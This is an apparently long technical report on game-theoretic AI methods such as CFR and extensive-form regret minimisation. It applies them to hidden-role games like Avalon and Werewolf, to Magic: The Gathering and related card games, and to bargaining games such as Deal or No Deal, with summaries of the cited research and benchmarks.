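The results in the last column are much worse. In a two-player game with no draws, optimal play guarantees the two sides win rates that add up to 100%. The agent's two figures add up to 57%, and a better-trained opponent might lower them further. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable for teams that can't share randomness, but as an attacker, the agent also loses to opponents that follow simple rules, so much of the shortfall is probably due to poor play.

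Truthful declarations did not emerge from training. Aristi Reina and colleagues suggest this was because the agent's summary of the game left out much of the history, and because teammates who learn separately can't find improvements that need all of them to change. They got their best results by requiring attackers to tell the truth and letting only the defenders learn when to lie.

Cheap talk makes the second problem worse, because words have no fixed meaning in the mathematics of the game. If everyone said "fire" for gold and "gold" for fire, the declarations would be just as informative. As long as nobody acts on declarations, an attacker gains nothing by making honest ones. Programs that learn from scratch also lack the shared language that people start with, so they have to develop one while opponents are listening.

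### What whispering is worth

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines equilibrium for these games. It splits each player into a loyal version and a traitor version, only one of which plays in any given game. The loyal versions form one team and the traitor versions form the other. An equilibrium is then the loyal team's best strategy when the traitors know that strategy and respond as well as they can.

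The order matters because if the traitors had to commit to a strategy first, the loyal players could adopt a long random passphrase that the traitors couldn't know. Saying it at the start would show who was loyal, so the roles would no longer be hidden.

How much players gain from talking depends on the game and on who can hear them. Suppose five players each choose 0 or 1, one of them is secretly a traitor, and the loyal team wins only if all five choices match. If nobody can talk, the loyal team can guarantee a 1 in 16 chance of winning. Public discussion doesn't improve this, because the traitor hears everything and can choose the other number. If pairs of players can whisper, the loyal team can guarantee a 1 in 6 chance.

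Public talk is decisive in another of their examples. Two loyal players and a traitor vote for a winner, and the winner's team gets the prize. If the loyal players have identical role cards, the traitor can imitate them perfectly, and they can win at most two times in three. If one loyal card is red and the other blue, everyone can announce a colour. When the traitor names red or blue, the one player who names the other colour must be loyal. Naming neither exposes the traitor, so the loyal team wins every time.

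Whispering also makes equilibria easier to compute. The game can be modelled with a trusted referee, to whom every player privately reports what they know and who then tells each player what to do. Loyal players report honestly and obey, while traitors may lie. Only the referee and the traitors still make decisions, so if the traitors act as one player, this is a two-player zero-sum game and CFR's guarantee applies again. If the original game has *H* positions and at most *k* traitors, the new one has at most *H*^(*k*+1) positions.

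Players can replace the referee with a cryptographic protocol, in which they carry out the referee's calculations by exchanging private messages without revealing anyone's information. This works as long as fewer than half of them are traitors. Carminati and colleagues use these protocols to show that, for a fixed number of players, a computer can find the value of the game in polynomial time. If the players can only talk publicly, the problem is NP-hard, and Carminati and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can always solve it in finite time.

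They applied the method to Avalon, where further simplifications cut the five- and six-player games to 10⁸ positions or fewer. Predictive CFR+ brought exploitability below 0.001 in under ten minutes on the largest version, and a slower method then found the exact values. These are the chances that the Resistance can guarantee:

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
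| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, and one Spy hidden from Merlin | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin, and two Spies hidden from Merlin | 27.8% | 29.1% |

With Merlin alone, the Resistance's value of two-thirds is the highest possible, because the Assassin can always guess at random among the three Resistance players and find Merlin one time in three. The Resistance therefore always completes its missions and gives the Assassin no useful clue.

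In the last row, Merlin sees no Spies. The Resistance still wins more than 20% of the time because the Merlin card marks one loyal player as different from the others, as the coloured cards did in the voting game. If the card's only effect were to give the Assassin a guess, the Resistance would win two-thirds of 30%, or 20%.

DeepRole played the five-player game with Merlin. When all five players were copies of DeepRole, the Resistance won 34.4% of the time, about half of what it could guarantee with perfect whispering. Some of that gap comes from DeepRole's mistakes, and separating their effect from the effect of ignoring talk would require knowing the value of the silent game. DeepRole beat average players without using talk, but ignoring it may have given up a large share of the games the Resistance could win.

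People can't easily use these optimal strategies. They usually talk in public, don't run cryptographic protocols, and would struggle to follow a plan like the one in the third row for five players, which has an exact value of 731/1782.

### Turning conversation into a list of moves

CFR needs a list of possible actions, and nobody can list everything a Werewolf player might say. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, therefore group statements in the way that poker programs group hands. Their game has two werewolves, three villagers, a Seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player from being killed. Training repeats four steps:

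1. A language model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, plays all the roles and suggests several different statements each time it has to speak.
2. A second model turns each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering method sorts similar statements into a small number of groups for each role.
3. Deep CFR plays a simplified game in which speaking means choosing a group. Votes and night actions stay as they are.
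4. The researchers use the regrets to mark which of the suggested statements were better, and retrain the language model to prefer those.

The retrained model produces new kinds of statement, which form new groups. In the first round of training, one group contained statements in which werewolves accidentally admitted their role. That group later disappeared, and others emerged in which a werewolf claimed to be the Seer and invented results, or defended a partner by casting suspicion on someone else. The Seer learned to ask all the villagers to vote together against a known werewolf.

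The paper's description of the fourth step contradicts its formula. Under the formula, a statement has high regret if it would have done better than the current strategy, but the paper says that training prefers statements with low regret. Taken literally, this would teach the model to speak badly. The results suggest that the error is in the description rather than the program. Over three rounds of training, the agent's win rate against the final version rose from 54% to 73% as the werewolves and from 18% to 27% as the village.

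The comparison with other methods is less clear. Against the same opponent, an agent with a hand-written list of 13 kinds of statement won 66% of its games as the werewolves and 21% as the village. The best rival, which used reinforcement learning to choose among a language model's suggestions, won 69% and 25%. Each figure comes from 100 games, so Xu and colleagues' lead over that rival could easily be due to chance.

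Grouping statements also has the weaknesses of grouping poker hands, and possibly worse ones. The clustering method may group two sentences that differ only in the word "not", even though they can have opposite effects on a vote. An opponent can say something that fits none of the groups. Werewolf has more than two players, so CFR would have no guarantee even with perfect groups. Unlike the Temple of Terror team, the researchers did not train opponents to look for weaknesses.

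### Language models at Werewolf in 2026

General-purpose language models can play Werewolf without CFR. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran about 31,500 eight-player games between leading models from early 2026. They rated each model separately in each role, because a model assigned to the stronger side more often would otherwise look better than it is. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first and GPT-5 mini last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning did poorly as the Seer, which suggests they had trouble sharing what they knew without attracting suspicion.

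Before the tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight roles to test whether the rules were fair. The village won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. They said the Seer could announce their role at once and the Doctor could then protect them every night. This plan depends on the players talking, because a silent Seer can use what they learn only in their own vote.

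The researchers changed several rules to make the game more even, and the village's win rate fell to 56.7%. The Doctor seems to have mattered less than they thought. Most of the drop, from 72.4% to 60.6%, came when they fixed the speaking and voting order and stopped expelling a random player after a tied vote. They also banned the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row and rotated the order, but these two changes together lowered the rate by only another four points, which is within the margin of error.

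Weaker models can't make much use of a discussion. *SocialGym* (2026) counted how often players on the village side voted for a werewolf. GPT-5 mini did so 77% of the time, compared with 39% for random votes. Its rate rose from 73% on the first day to 86% on the second. Two models with four billion parameters did no better than chance overall and got worse on the second day, when they voted for a werewolf about 15% of the time. GPT-5 mini did well here but came last in Game Arena, which also shows how much such scores depend on the other players.

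Training can improve small models. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model learned by playing every role against itself, and the werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. The training covered votes as well as conversation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better conversation.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) points out that ratings among language models don't show how the models compare with people. Two studies made that comparison, each with 16 volunteers who played five games apiece as the only human at the table. In *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), an agent trained to speak persuasively had the highest win rate, ahead of the humans' 40%, and received the fewest votes from them. The agent in *CaM-Wolf* (2026) won more often than the other AI players and also received the fewest human votes. Only ten of the volunteers in each study had played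 Werewolf before, and all 16 had to type their messages, without tone of voice or facial expression.

Aristi Reina and colleagues let visitors at a university festival play Temple of Terror themselves or secretly have a language model play for them. Over nine games, the models won 60% of the time as attackers and 45% as defenders, compared with 52% and 43% for people. About one participant in five correctly identified a model. Nine games are too few to show whether the models or the people played better.

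Newer models may be considerably stronger, but the Game Arena ratings for Werewolf don't cover them. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform's later leaderboard, whose ten games include poker, bargaining and a word-association game, but not Werewolf.

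## Can it play Magic: The Gathering and similar card games?

In Magic: The Gathering, two players build their own decks, usually of 60 cards, and use them to summon creatures and cast spells. Each player starts with 20 life, and a player usually wins by reducing the opponent's life to zero. Cards called lands produce mana, which players use to play their other cards. *Magic: The Gathering Is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) classes the game, like poker, as a two-player zero-sum game of chance and hidden information. CFR's theory therefore applies, provided the game's length is limited.

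Magic's size is the obstacle to using CFR, and there appears to be no published attempt, even on a reduced form of the game. The best evidence about strong play comes from two simpler, related games, Hearthstone and Legends of Code and Magic, where the leading program used reinforcement learning.

### A small bluff

Magic players bluff for the same reason poker players do. Suppose an attacker has a small creature and one hidden card, and the defender has a bigger creature. The hidden card has a one-in-four chance of being a trick, a spell that makes the small creature win the fight, and is otherwise useless. An unblocked attack earns the attacker one point. If the defender blocks, the attacker gains three points with the trick and loses two without it. Not attacking earns nothing.

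With the trick, the attacker should always attack. Without it, they should attack two times in nine. The defender should block one attack in three. At those rates, the defender does equally well by blocking or not, and a bluff earns as much as not attacking. CFR would find this answer almost immediately. In a real game, though, nobody knows in advance what the damage or the lost creature is worth, because that depends on how both players play the remaining turns.

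### How many hands?

A Magic player starts with seven cards, so a deck of 60 different cards has 386,206,920 possible opening hands, about 290,000 times as many as hold'em's 1,326. A program like ReBeL would need to store a probability for each possible hand of each player, which would take about three gigabytes for a single position.

Most decks contain repeated cards, and this makes a big difference:

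| Situation | Possible hands |
|---|---|
| Hold'em | 1,326 |
| Magic, 24 copies of one land and four copies each of nine other cards | 10,945 |
| Magic, 60 different cards | 386,206,920 |
| Magic, unknown deck, seven different cards from 27,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ |

The problem is smaller than the last row suggests, because some decks are far more popular than others. But a program that doesn't know the opponent's deck also has to consider what the opponent might draw later, so listing possible hands is not enough.

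The order of the deck matters less than it may seem, because neither player knows it after the shuffle and CFR can treat each draw as a chance event instead of listing every order. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, puts the number of hidden states in Legends of Code and Magic at about 2¹⁰¹, but a five-card hand from a known deck of 30 different cards has only 142,506 possibilities. The remaining possibilities must come from the order of the deck or from not knowing which cards are in it. However, some Magic cards let a player look at the top of their deck, and what they see becomes private information.

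Magic is simpler than poker in one respect. The players draw from separate decks, so holding a card doesn't make the opponent less likely to have it. But similar Magic hands are hard to group because hands have no fixed order of strength. A spell that destroys a creature, for example, is excellent against one deck and useless against another. Even in poker, a finer grouping sometimes produced a worse strategy.

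### Long turns and changing rules

A hold'em player makes one decision and then waits for the opponent. *Causal Reinforcement Learning for Complex Card Games* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single Magic turn takes 10 to 20 decisions, usually with 2 to 15 legal actions each. Fifteen decisions with four options each allow about a billion sequences, although many lead to the same position.

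The opponent also acts during the turn. Players can respond to many actions and to each other's responses, and the last response takes effect first. Combat adds more choices. If five creatures attack and the defender has five creatures, each defending creature can block any one attacker or stay out, which gives 7,776 ways to block.

*A Taxonomy of Collectible Card Games from a Game-Playing AI Perspective* (Vieira, Tavares and Chaimowicz, 2024) lists Magic's rulebook at 290 pages, and individual cards change the rules. For example, one card wins the game for a player with at least 40 life. CFR needs only a program that applies the rules correctly, so complicated rules slow it down but don't invalidate it. The variety of cards is a bigger problem for a neural network, which has to play well with combinations that weren't in its training data.

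### Choosing a deck

Choosing a deck is part of the game, because each player does it without knowing what the other will bring. Suppose there are only three decks. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. In equilibrium, players choose A with probability 4/7, B with probability 1/7 and C with probability 2/7. B has the best single match-up, but players choose it least often because it loses to A, the most popular deck.

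To work out those percentages, a program first has to know how well each deck does against each of the others when both sides play properly. Ten decks make 45 pairings to solve. *Mapping Hearthstone Deck Spaces through MAP-Elites with Sliding Boundaries*, a 2019 paper on deck building, points out that the deck has to suit the style of play. A deck built for quick damage needs different tactics from one that first takes control of the board.

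If the players show each other their deck lists before they start, as they do in many tournaments, CFR can treat each pairing of decks as a separate game. If they don't, the pairings are connected, because a player has to choose the same opening moves against every deck the opponent might have, and may delay playing a card that would reveal their own deck. The choice of deck then becomes another hidden move at the top of a much larger game tree.

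### What Turing-completeness proves

A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, according to a fixed table of rules. Churchill and colleagues showed how to build one out of Magic cards in a two-player game.

Each cell of the tape is a creature. Its type (Elf, Giant, Rhino and so on) represents one of 18 symbols, and its toughness, which is the damage needed to kill it, represents its distance from the cell that the machine is reading. The machine works in three steps:

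1. Alice casts a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by two for the turn. This kills only the creature in the current cell, which has a toughness of two.
2. The death triggers another card, which creates a new creature. The players have used other cards to edit its text, so that, for example, a dead Aetherborn produces a white Sliver. The new type is the symbol that the machine writes.
3. The new creature's colour determines the direction of movement. Two more spells raise the toughness of the creatures on one side by one and lower it on the other, which shifts the whole tape by one cell.

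The cards on the table force every move. If the machine stops, Alice wins, and if it runs forever, the game is a draw under the rules. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every such machine whether it will stop. So no algorithm can determine the outcome of every Magic position, even when nothing is hidden and neither player has any decisions left.

*Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) extends the construction by letting players choose the numbers the machine works on. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) and *Deciding winning strategies in Yu-Gi-Oh! TCG is hard* (2026) cover two other card games.

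These theorems have little bearing on ordinary play. They rule out a method that works for every position, but a program can play well without handling positions that almost never occur. Churchill and colleagues give a legal tournament deck that can build the machine on the first turn, but only with the right draw. CFR's proof requires a finite game, and limiting the total number of actions would make Magic finite. Limiting turns would not be enough, because some card combinations can repeat forever within one turn. Size would remain the main difficulty, since even no-limit hold'em, which is finite, is too large to solve exactly.

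### Programs that play Magic

The early programs used random sampling. Colin Ward and Peter Cowling applied Monte Carlo search to card selection in Magic in 2009. In 2012, they and Edward Powley published a tree-search method that makes several guesses at the hidden cards, searches each one, and combines the results. PimBot handles Mr X's location in Scotland Yard in much the same way.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues built a reduced version of Magic with five fixed decks and 56 different cards. They trained one program with PPO, a general-purpose policy gradient method, and another with a variant of PPO that uses a hand-written model of how mana, creatures and life affect the chance of winning. Win rates ranged from 12% with a slow deck that builds up mana to 71% with an aggressive red one. PPO did better with three decks and the variant with two. A simple script playing the red deck did about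 as well as either program.

Each figure comes from only two training runs, and a low win rate may be partly due to a weak deck. The researchers did not measure exploitability or test the programs against expert players.

Language models can play Magic with the full rules. mage-bench's *About the Project* describes a benchmark in which they play each other through XMage, an open-source program that enforces the rules. The benchmark's creator writes that "even frontier models play pretty bad Magic". GregorStocks reports in *LLM Benchmark Results* that 36 models played 214 games in the second season, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with a rating of 1,747, ten points ahead of GPT-5.2. With roughly a dozen games per model, that gap is too small to show which model is better, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both since released stronger models.

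MTG Auto Deck's *MTG Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can carry out legal turns without a program to enforce the rules. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 95.4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.3. GPT-5.5 also marked the answers, which could have favoured it. The scores suggest that the best models can follow Magic's rules, but playing well is much harder. *UrzaGPT* (2025) trains language models to pick cards when building a deck.

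### ByteRL

Researchers designed Legends of Code and Magic as a small collectible card game for testing AI. In version 1.5, the game generates 120 new cards, and each player secretly builds a 30-card deck from them, with at most two copies of any card. That allows about 10³¹ decks. During the battle that follows, card effects are never random and players can't respond during their opponent's turn.

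Earlier programs usually learned deck building and battle separately, keeping one fixed while training the other. *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Legends of Code and Magic)* (2023) introduced ByteRL, which learns both together, so it also uses battle results to improve its card choices. It uses a policy gradient to learn a good response to a mixture of its own earlier versions. ByteRL's designers claim that its latest version, and not only the average of all its versions, approaches an equilibrium.

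ByteRL, which doesn't look ahead when it plays, won both titles at the game's 2022 competition. *Mastering Strategy Card Game (Hearthstone) with Improved Techniques* (2023) adapted the approach to Hearthstone, a commercial game with thousands of cards. The adapted program beat a player who had ranked in China's top ten. Vieira and colleagues give the score as three wins to none in a best-of-five match. A program would win a single match by that score against an equal opponent one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence of superhuman play.

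### Training an opponent to beat it

Haluška and Schmid (2024) gave ByteRL a harder test in *Learning to Beat ByteRL* by training an opponent solely to beat it at Legends of Code and Magic. They first trained a small neural network to copy ByteRL's moves from about 110,000 games. The copy had no memory of earlier turns but still won 42.4% of battles against the original. They then improved it with PPO, using ByteRL as its only opponent.

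To make training easier, they limited the number of card pools (sets of 120 cards) that could come up. ByteRL picked the decks for both sides, so the results concern only the battle. The table shows how often the trained opponent won:

| Card pools | Starting from the copy | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 90.4% | 81.2% |
| 64 | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| 128 | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| 256 | 80.1% | 72.0% |
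| 512 | 73.4% | 53.3% |
| 1,024 | 54.2% | 41.8% |

ByteRL is probably not hard to exploit in the full game, despite the falling win rates. Both players see the card pool, so a perfect opponent could prepare a separate reply for each pool. If the 32 pools are typical, that opponent would win about 90% of battles across all pools. The win rates more likely fell because one small network struggled to learn so many replies. Haluška and Schmid also stopped most runs early, once the win rate passed 75%.

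A 90% win rate against ByteRL puts its exploitability at about 0.8. On the same scale, ReBeL's exploitability in Liar's Dice was at most 0.024. ByteRL had beaten every rival in its competition, but its battle play was far from an equilibrium.

### Adding search

Rubin's program adds search to a network that imitates NeteaseOPD, the runner-up in 2022. It tries different plans for its whole turn and samples cards that the opponent might hold. For each sample, it simulates the opponent's next turn, then picks the plan with the best average result. Against ByteRL, the network won 26.8% of battles without search and 51.35% with it. The second figure comes from 10,000 games, so the small lead is probably real. Another version, which imitated ByteRL and had access to the opponent's deck, won 60.4%.

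Rubin repeated Haluška and Schmid's attack and again won about 90% of battles against ByteRL. The same attack won 62% against the search program when it used 16 samples and 69% when it used 64. The 16-sample version was only about equal to ByteRL in direct play, so search reduced exploitability much more than it improved ordinary results.

Even 62% is well above the 50% that equilibrium play would allow when both players have the same deck and take turns going first. Rubin ran each attack only once. Both search programs knew the opponent's deck list, so they may be easier to exploit in normal play. Rubin's program also used more memory than the competition allowed.

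### Which reduced versions could CFR solve?

Endgames are the simplest candidates for CFR. Suppose both deck lists are public, each player has two hidden cards, and each has 40 different cards that the other hasn't seen. Each player then has 780 possible hands, which makes 608,400 combinations, fewer than the 1.6 million ways to deal two hold'em hands. If the game must end within a turn or two and few actions are legal, CFR could solve it. The program would still need both players' ranges at the start of the endgame.

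Complete games with fixed decks would be harder but may be possible if the decks contain few different cards and the game is short. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues' five decks have far fewer possible hands than a deck of 60 different cards, but the long turns in games with these decks would still produce a very large tree. Legends of Code and Magic with two known decks is probably a better first test, because players cannot interrupt each other's turns and the result could be checked using Haluška and Schmid's attack. Nobody appears to have published a CFR solution to any of these versions.

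Haluška and Schmid say that current search methods are unusable in collectible card games because they list every possible state. Rubin adds that sampling versions of CFR converge too slowly, and leaves sampling methods with better theoretical guarantees to future work. These objections are strongest when the decks are unknown. Even then, the results of Obscuro in Fog of War chess and Ataraxos in Stratego suggest that a game's size alone need not prevent strong play.

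## Can it bargain over a fixed set of offers?

CFR can run on a bargaining game if the rules list every possible offer, because each offer is then one more action in the game tree. But as in the demand game, its average strategies may not form an equilibrium, because, unlike in Magic, both sides can gain from a deal and both miss out if they fail to agree. An extension of CFR, called extensive-form regret minimisation, came closer than CFR to a suitable kind of equilibrium in a small bargaining game, but a program built with it lost to simple rules of thumb in a supply-chain simulation.

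### Deal or No Deal

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a pool of items. Both see the pool, but each knows only their own values for the items. They take turns proposing a split, and the other player can accept or make a counter-offer. If they run out of turns, both get nothing.

Hagan's (2026) Brown University thesis, *Extensive-Form Regret Minimization for Negotiation Games*, uses a small version with two types of item. In one instance, the pool holds one item of each type, say a book and a hat. The first player values the book at 3 and the hat at 2, while the second values the book at 5 and the hat at 0.

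| First player gets | Second player gets | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Book | Hat | 3 | 0 |
| Hat | Book | 2 | 5 |
| Nothing | Both | 0 | 5 |

The third split has the highest total, but equilibrium play may not lead to it, even if both players know all the values. Suppose the first player makes a single offer, which the second can only accept or refuse. The second player does equally well by accepting or refusing a worthless offer, so there are equilibria with three different outcomes. If the second player accepts every offer, the first takes both items. If the second player refuses every worthless offer, the first has to give up the book. If the second player accepts the hat but refuses to leave with nothing, the first keeps the book and the hat goes to the second player, who has no use for it.

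The full game has three types of item, five to seven items in the pool and up to ten turns. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models for Game-Theoretic Opponent Modeling* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) estimates that it has about 1.4 × 10¹³ information sets. That is almost exactly as many as limit hold'em has after merging suits, so a table of regrets would be possible but would take a lot of memory and computation. It is less clear how useful the resulting strategies would be.

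### Sealed envelopes

A coarse correlated equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by ignoring the joint pattern of play from the start. Game theorists often describe such patterns with an imaginary mediator, who randomly draws a complete plan for every player and privately recommends moves from it. In a game with several moves, whether players can gain by disobeying depends on when they see each recommendation and what happens after they disobey.

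*Computing Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Sequential Games* (2019) describes each recommendation in an extensive-form correlated equilibrium as sealed in an envelope. A player opens the envelope on reaching the decision it concerns, then chooses whether to follow the recommendation. A player who disobeys gets no more recommendations. The recommendations form an equilibrium if no player, after opening any envelope, could earn more on average by switching to another plan for the rest of the game.

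*Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) introduced a looser version of the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, called the extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players must decide whether to obey each recommendation before seeing it. In an agent-form correlated equilibrium, a player who disobeys one recommendation still receives and follows the later ones.

A player can benefit from being able to return to following recommendations after disobeying one. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two people who want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. A mediator recommends the same event to both, choosing each event with equal probability. One of them can also upgrade both seats for free, which is worth an extra point to each if they meet, but the mediator recommends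 ordinary seats. That person earns 1.5 on average by obeying, and would earn 2.5 by upgrading and still following the advice about the event. The recommendations are still an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, because a person who disobeys the seat recommendation no longer receives advice about which event to attend.

In self-play, the record of past games serves as the mediator, and regret measures how much a player would have gained by deviating from the recommended actions in a particular way.

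### What CFR overlooks

Morrill and colleagues illustrate these ways of disobeying with a driver who has been given route directions. One driver follows the directions to some part of the city and ignores them after that. Another ignores them at a single junction. CFR guards against a third way of disobeying, in which the driver ignores the directions until reaching a certain part of the city and follows them from there.

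They show what this misses with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which both players lose if they choose the same action. After choosing, the first player also privately predicts whether the opponent will play Rock. A correct prediction of "Rock" earns a bonus *b*, and a correct "not Rock" earns *b*/3. Learning programs tend to fall into a cycle in which they never match and play the other six combinations equally often. A first player who has chosen Rock should therefore predict "not Rock". After Paper or Scissors, the opponent plays Rock half the time, so the larger bonus makes "Rock" the better prediction.

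CFR leaves the player's own probabilities out of its regrets, so it values the prediction after Rock as if the player had chosen Rock in every round. The opponent plays Rock in a third of all rounds, so predicting "Rock" seems to earn *b*/3, and "not Rock" only 2*b*/9. CFR therefore ends up predicting "Rock" in exactly the rounds when the opponent never plays it. Its predictions earn *b*/3 on average but could earn 4*b*/9. In Morrill and colleagues' tests, more iterations did not remove this kind of gap.

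### Extensive-form regret minimisation

*Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2021) introduced extensive-form regret minimisation (EFR) to guard against more ways of disobeying. EFR works like CFR but can keep several sets of regret totals at each information set, and each set of totals weights the rounds differently.

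For the prediction after Rock, one set of regret totals can weight rounds as CFR does, and another can weight each round by the probability that the player chose Rock in it. The opponent doesn't play Rock in those rounds, so the regret for not predicting "not Rock" keeps growing until the program changes its prediction. At each information set, EFR looks for action probabilities that keep all these totals small.

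The strongest version covers every combination of obeying, disobeying without opening the envelope, and disobeying after opening it. If a player has made *d* earlier decisions with *n* actions each, this can take about *n*^*d* weightings at one information set. Another version, called TIPS, covers players who follow the advice for a while, ignore it for a while and then follow it again. It needs only about *d* × *n* weightings. With 16 actions and four earlier decisions, that is 64 instead of 65,536.

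After *T* iterations, EFR guarantees that

average regret ≤ 2^(*k*+1) × *U* × *N* × √*D* / √*T*,

where *U* is the largest possible gain or loss and *N* is the player's number of information sets. *D* is roughly the number of weightings multiplied by the number of ways to change an action. The number *k* counts how often a player can disobey in response to an opened envelope and then disobey again later. When *k* is zero, this is CFR's limit with *D* in place of the number of actions, so guarding against more deviations makes the guarantee weaker for the same number of iterations.

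Morrill and colleagues tested EFR in Sheriff, a two-player game about smuggling and bribery with scores from −6 to 6. Against opponents that followed a fixed series of strategies, the version that guards against the same deviations as CFR averaged 0.48 points over 1,000 rounds, the TIPS version averaged 0.82 and the strongest version averaged 0.91. When the opponents were also learning, the averages were 0.34, 0.38 and 0.38, so the latter two versions lost most of their advantage.

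### A five-minute test

Hagan compared CFR with EFR in the small version of Deal or No Deal, which has three turns and ten possible instances. Each algorithm ran for 100 iterations. The table shows the most a player could still gain by disobeying when players must decide whether to disobey before opening each envelope.

| Algorithm | Distance from extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|
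| CFR | 1.289 |
| EFR, cheaper version with less reaction to advice (CSPS) | 1.155 |
| EFR, TIPS | 1.000 |
| EFR, strongest version | 0.818 |

This is the order the theory suggests. Four other algorithms, aimed at the stricter equilibrium in which players open the envelope first, also finished in the expected order, with distances falling from 1.020 to 0.704. If the algorithms were equally good and the two comparisons independent, the probability of getting both orders by chance would be 1 in 576.

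But Hagan used only one random seed, and picked 100 iterations after seeing that the distances for the stronger versions fluctuated widely in longer runs. The order of the versions may therefore change with other seeds or more iterations. All the runs together took about five minutes on an ordinary Mac, so repeating them with more seeds wouldn't take long. The strategies were also still far from equilibrium. The distance of 0.818 is about a sixth of the 5 points that the whole pool is worth to each player.

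Some of the improvement may be possible without EFR. The 1.020 figure comes from a form of CFR that also tracks regret for replacing one particular action with another. Any gain from disobeying before opening an envelope is also available after opening it, so this form of CFR was also at most 1.020 from the coarse equilibrium, nearly as close as TIPS. For the agent-form equilibria, EFR and the matching form of CFR did about equally well.

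In trial runs with CFR, the number of turns strongly affected which player earned more. The first player earned more with two turns, and the second player earned more with three. Hagan's explanation is that the last player to make an offer that the other can still accept takes most of the value. With two turns, a counter-offer from the second player would end the game, so they must accept the first offer or get nothing. By the same reasoning, the first player should also earn more with four turns, but the payoffs were about equal, so the explanation is incomplete.

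### Many partners at once

Hagan also built an agent for a supply-chain contest, part of a yearly competition for negotiating programs. Each simulated factory starts the day with a fixed contract to buy or sell a quantity of goods. It has to trade with other factories to match that quantity, and pays a penalty for any surplus or shortfall. A factory negotiates with several partners at once, and every offer names a quantity and a price.

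A negotiation with one partner can go about 10³² ways, given at least 40 possible offers and up to 20 rounds. Hagan reduced this to a game between one buyer and one seller, with four quantities, two prices and four rounds. The other partners appear only in the payoffs, which assume that each is equally likely to trade any number of units from zero to four. The reduced game has 4,932 information sets. EFR solved it in advance, and the agent looked up its moves in the resulting table.

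The agent scored 0.847 on average in a local simulation. Three simple programs that spread the day's trade across all their partners, two of them partly at random, scored between 1.050 and 1.055. A fourth program, Greedy, deals with each partner separately and scored 0.840, too close to the agent's score to distinguish the two. Hagan had not entered the agent in the live contest, which had not yet taken place when the thesis appeared in April 2026.

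Hagan attributes the gap to the reduced game, not the solver. If a factory needs eight units and two of its four partners quickly agree to supply four each, the factory should stop buying. The agent's table accounts for the day's original need and the number of negotiations still open, but not for how much the factory has already bought. No version of EFR can learn to react to that amount, because the reduced game leaves it out. The scores support this explanation, since Greedy also ignores the amount already bought and did about as badly without solving a game.

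The solver may have added to the problem, because Hagan used a very weak version of EFR that considers changing only one move at a time. Hagan says this leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, but Morrill and colleagues show that it need not. In one of their examples, a player who says "in" twice earns a point, and saying "out" at any time ends the game with nothing. If the plan is to say "out" both times, changing either answer alone gains nothing, so the program never learns to say "in". A negotiator faces the same problem if refusing an offer helps only when they also change their next offer. In Sheriff, a slightly stronger version of this method averaged 0.28 points against the fixed opponents, well below the 0.48 for the version that considers the type of change CFR uses.

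### Which split is fair?

Even an exact equilibrium would not determine how to divide the book and the hat. In 1950 John Nash proposed a separate rule for this, now called the Nash bargaining solution. Under this rule, the players choose the deal that gives the highest product of their gains compared with no deal. If the first player gets the hat and the second gets the book, the product is 2 × 5 = 10. The other three splits leave at least one player with no gain, so their products are zero.

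If the players can agree to a lottery, different ideas of fairness lead to different deals. Suppose they give the second player the book with probability *p* and otherwise let the first player take both items. On average, the first player then earns 5 − 3*p* and the second earns 5*p*.

| Goal | *p* | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 2 | 5 |
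| Highest product | 5/6 | 2.5 | 4.17 |
| Equal payoffs | 5/8 | 3.13 | 3.13 |

Someone has to choose one of these goals and build it into CFR or EFR, for example by changing the payoffs that the program tries to maximise.

### Bargaining with people

Li and colleagues built such goals into agents for the full version of Deal or No Deal. They used a double oracle method, rather than CFR, to build up a collection of strategies. A neural network predicts the other player's values from the offers so far. Before each move, the agent samples several possible sets of values from this network, simulates how the negotiation could continue, and picks the move that its search tried most often. The search can optimise either the agent's own payoff or the product of both players' payoffs.

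They trained more than 100 agents and chose four to test with people: the two that earned most against other programs, the most cooperative and the fairest. The fifth agent learned by ordinary self-play reinforcement learning, without search. The participants earned real money for each point, and each player's pool was worth 10 points.

| Person's opponent | Person's average | Opponent's average | Product |
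|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 6.93 | 6.93 | 48.0 |
| Fairest agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 44.2 |
| Most cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 41.4 |
| Self-play agent | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 |
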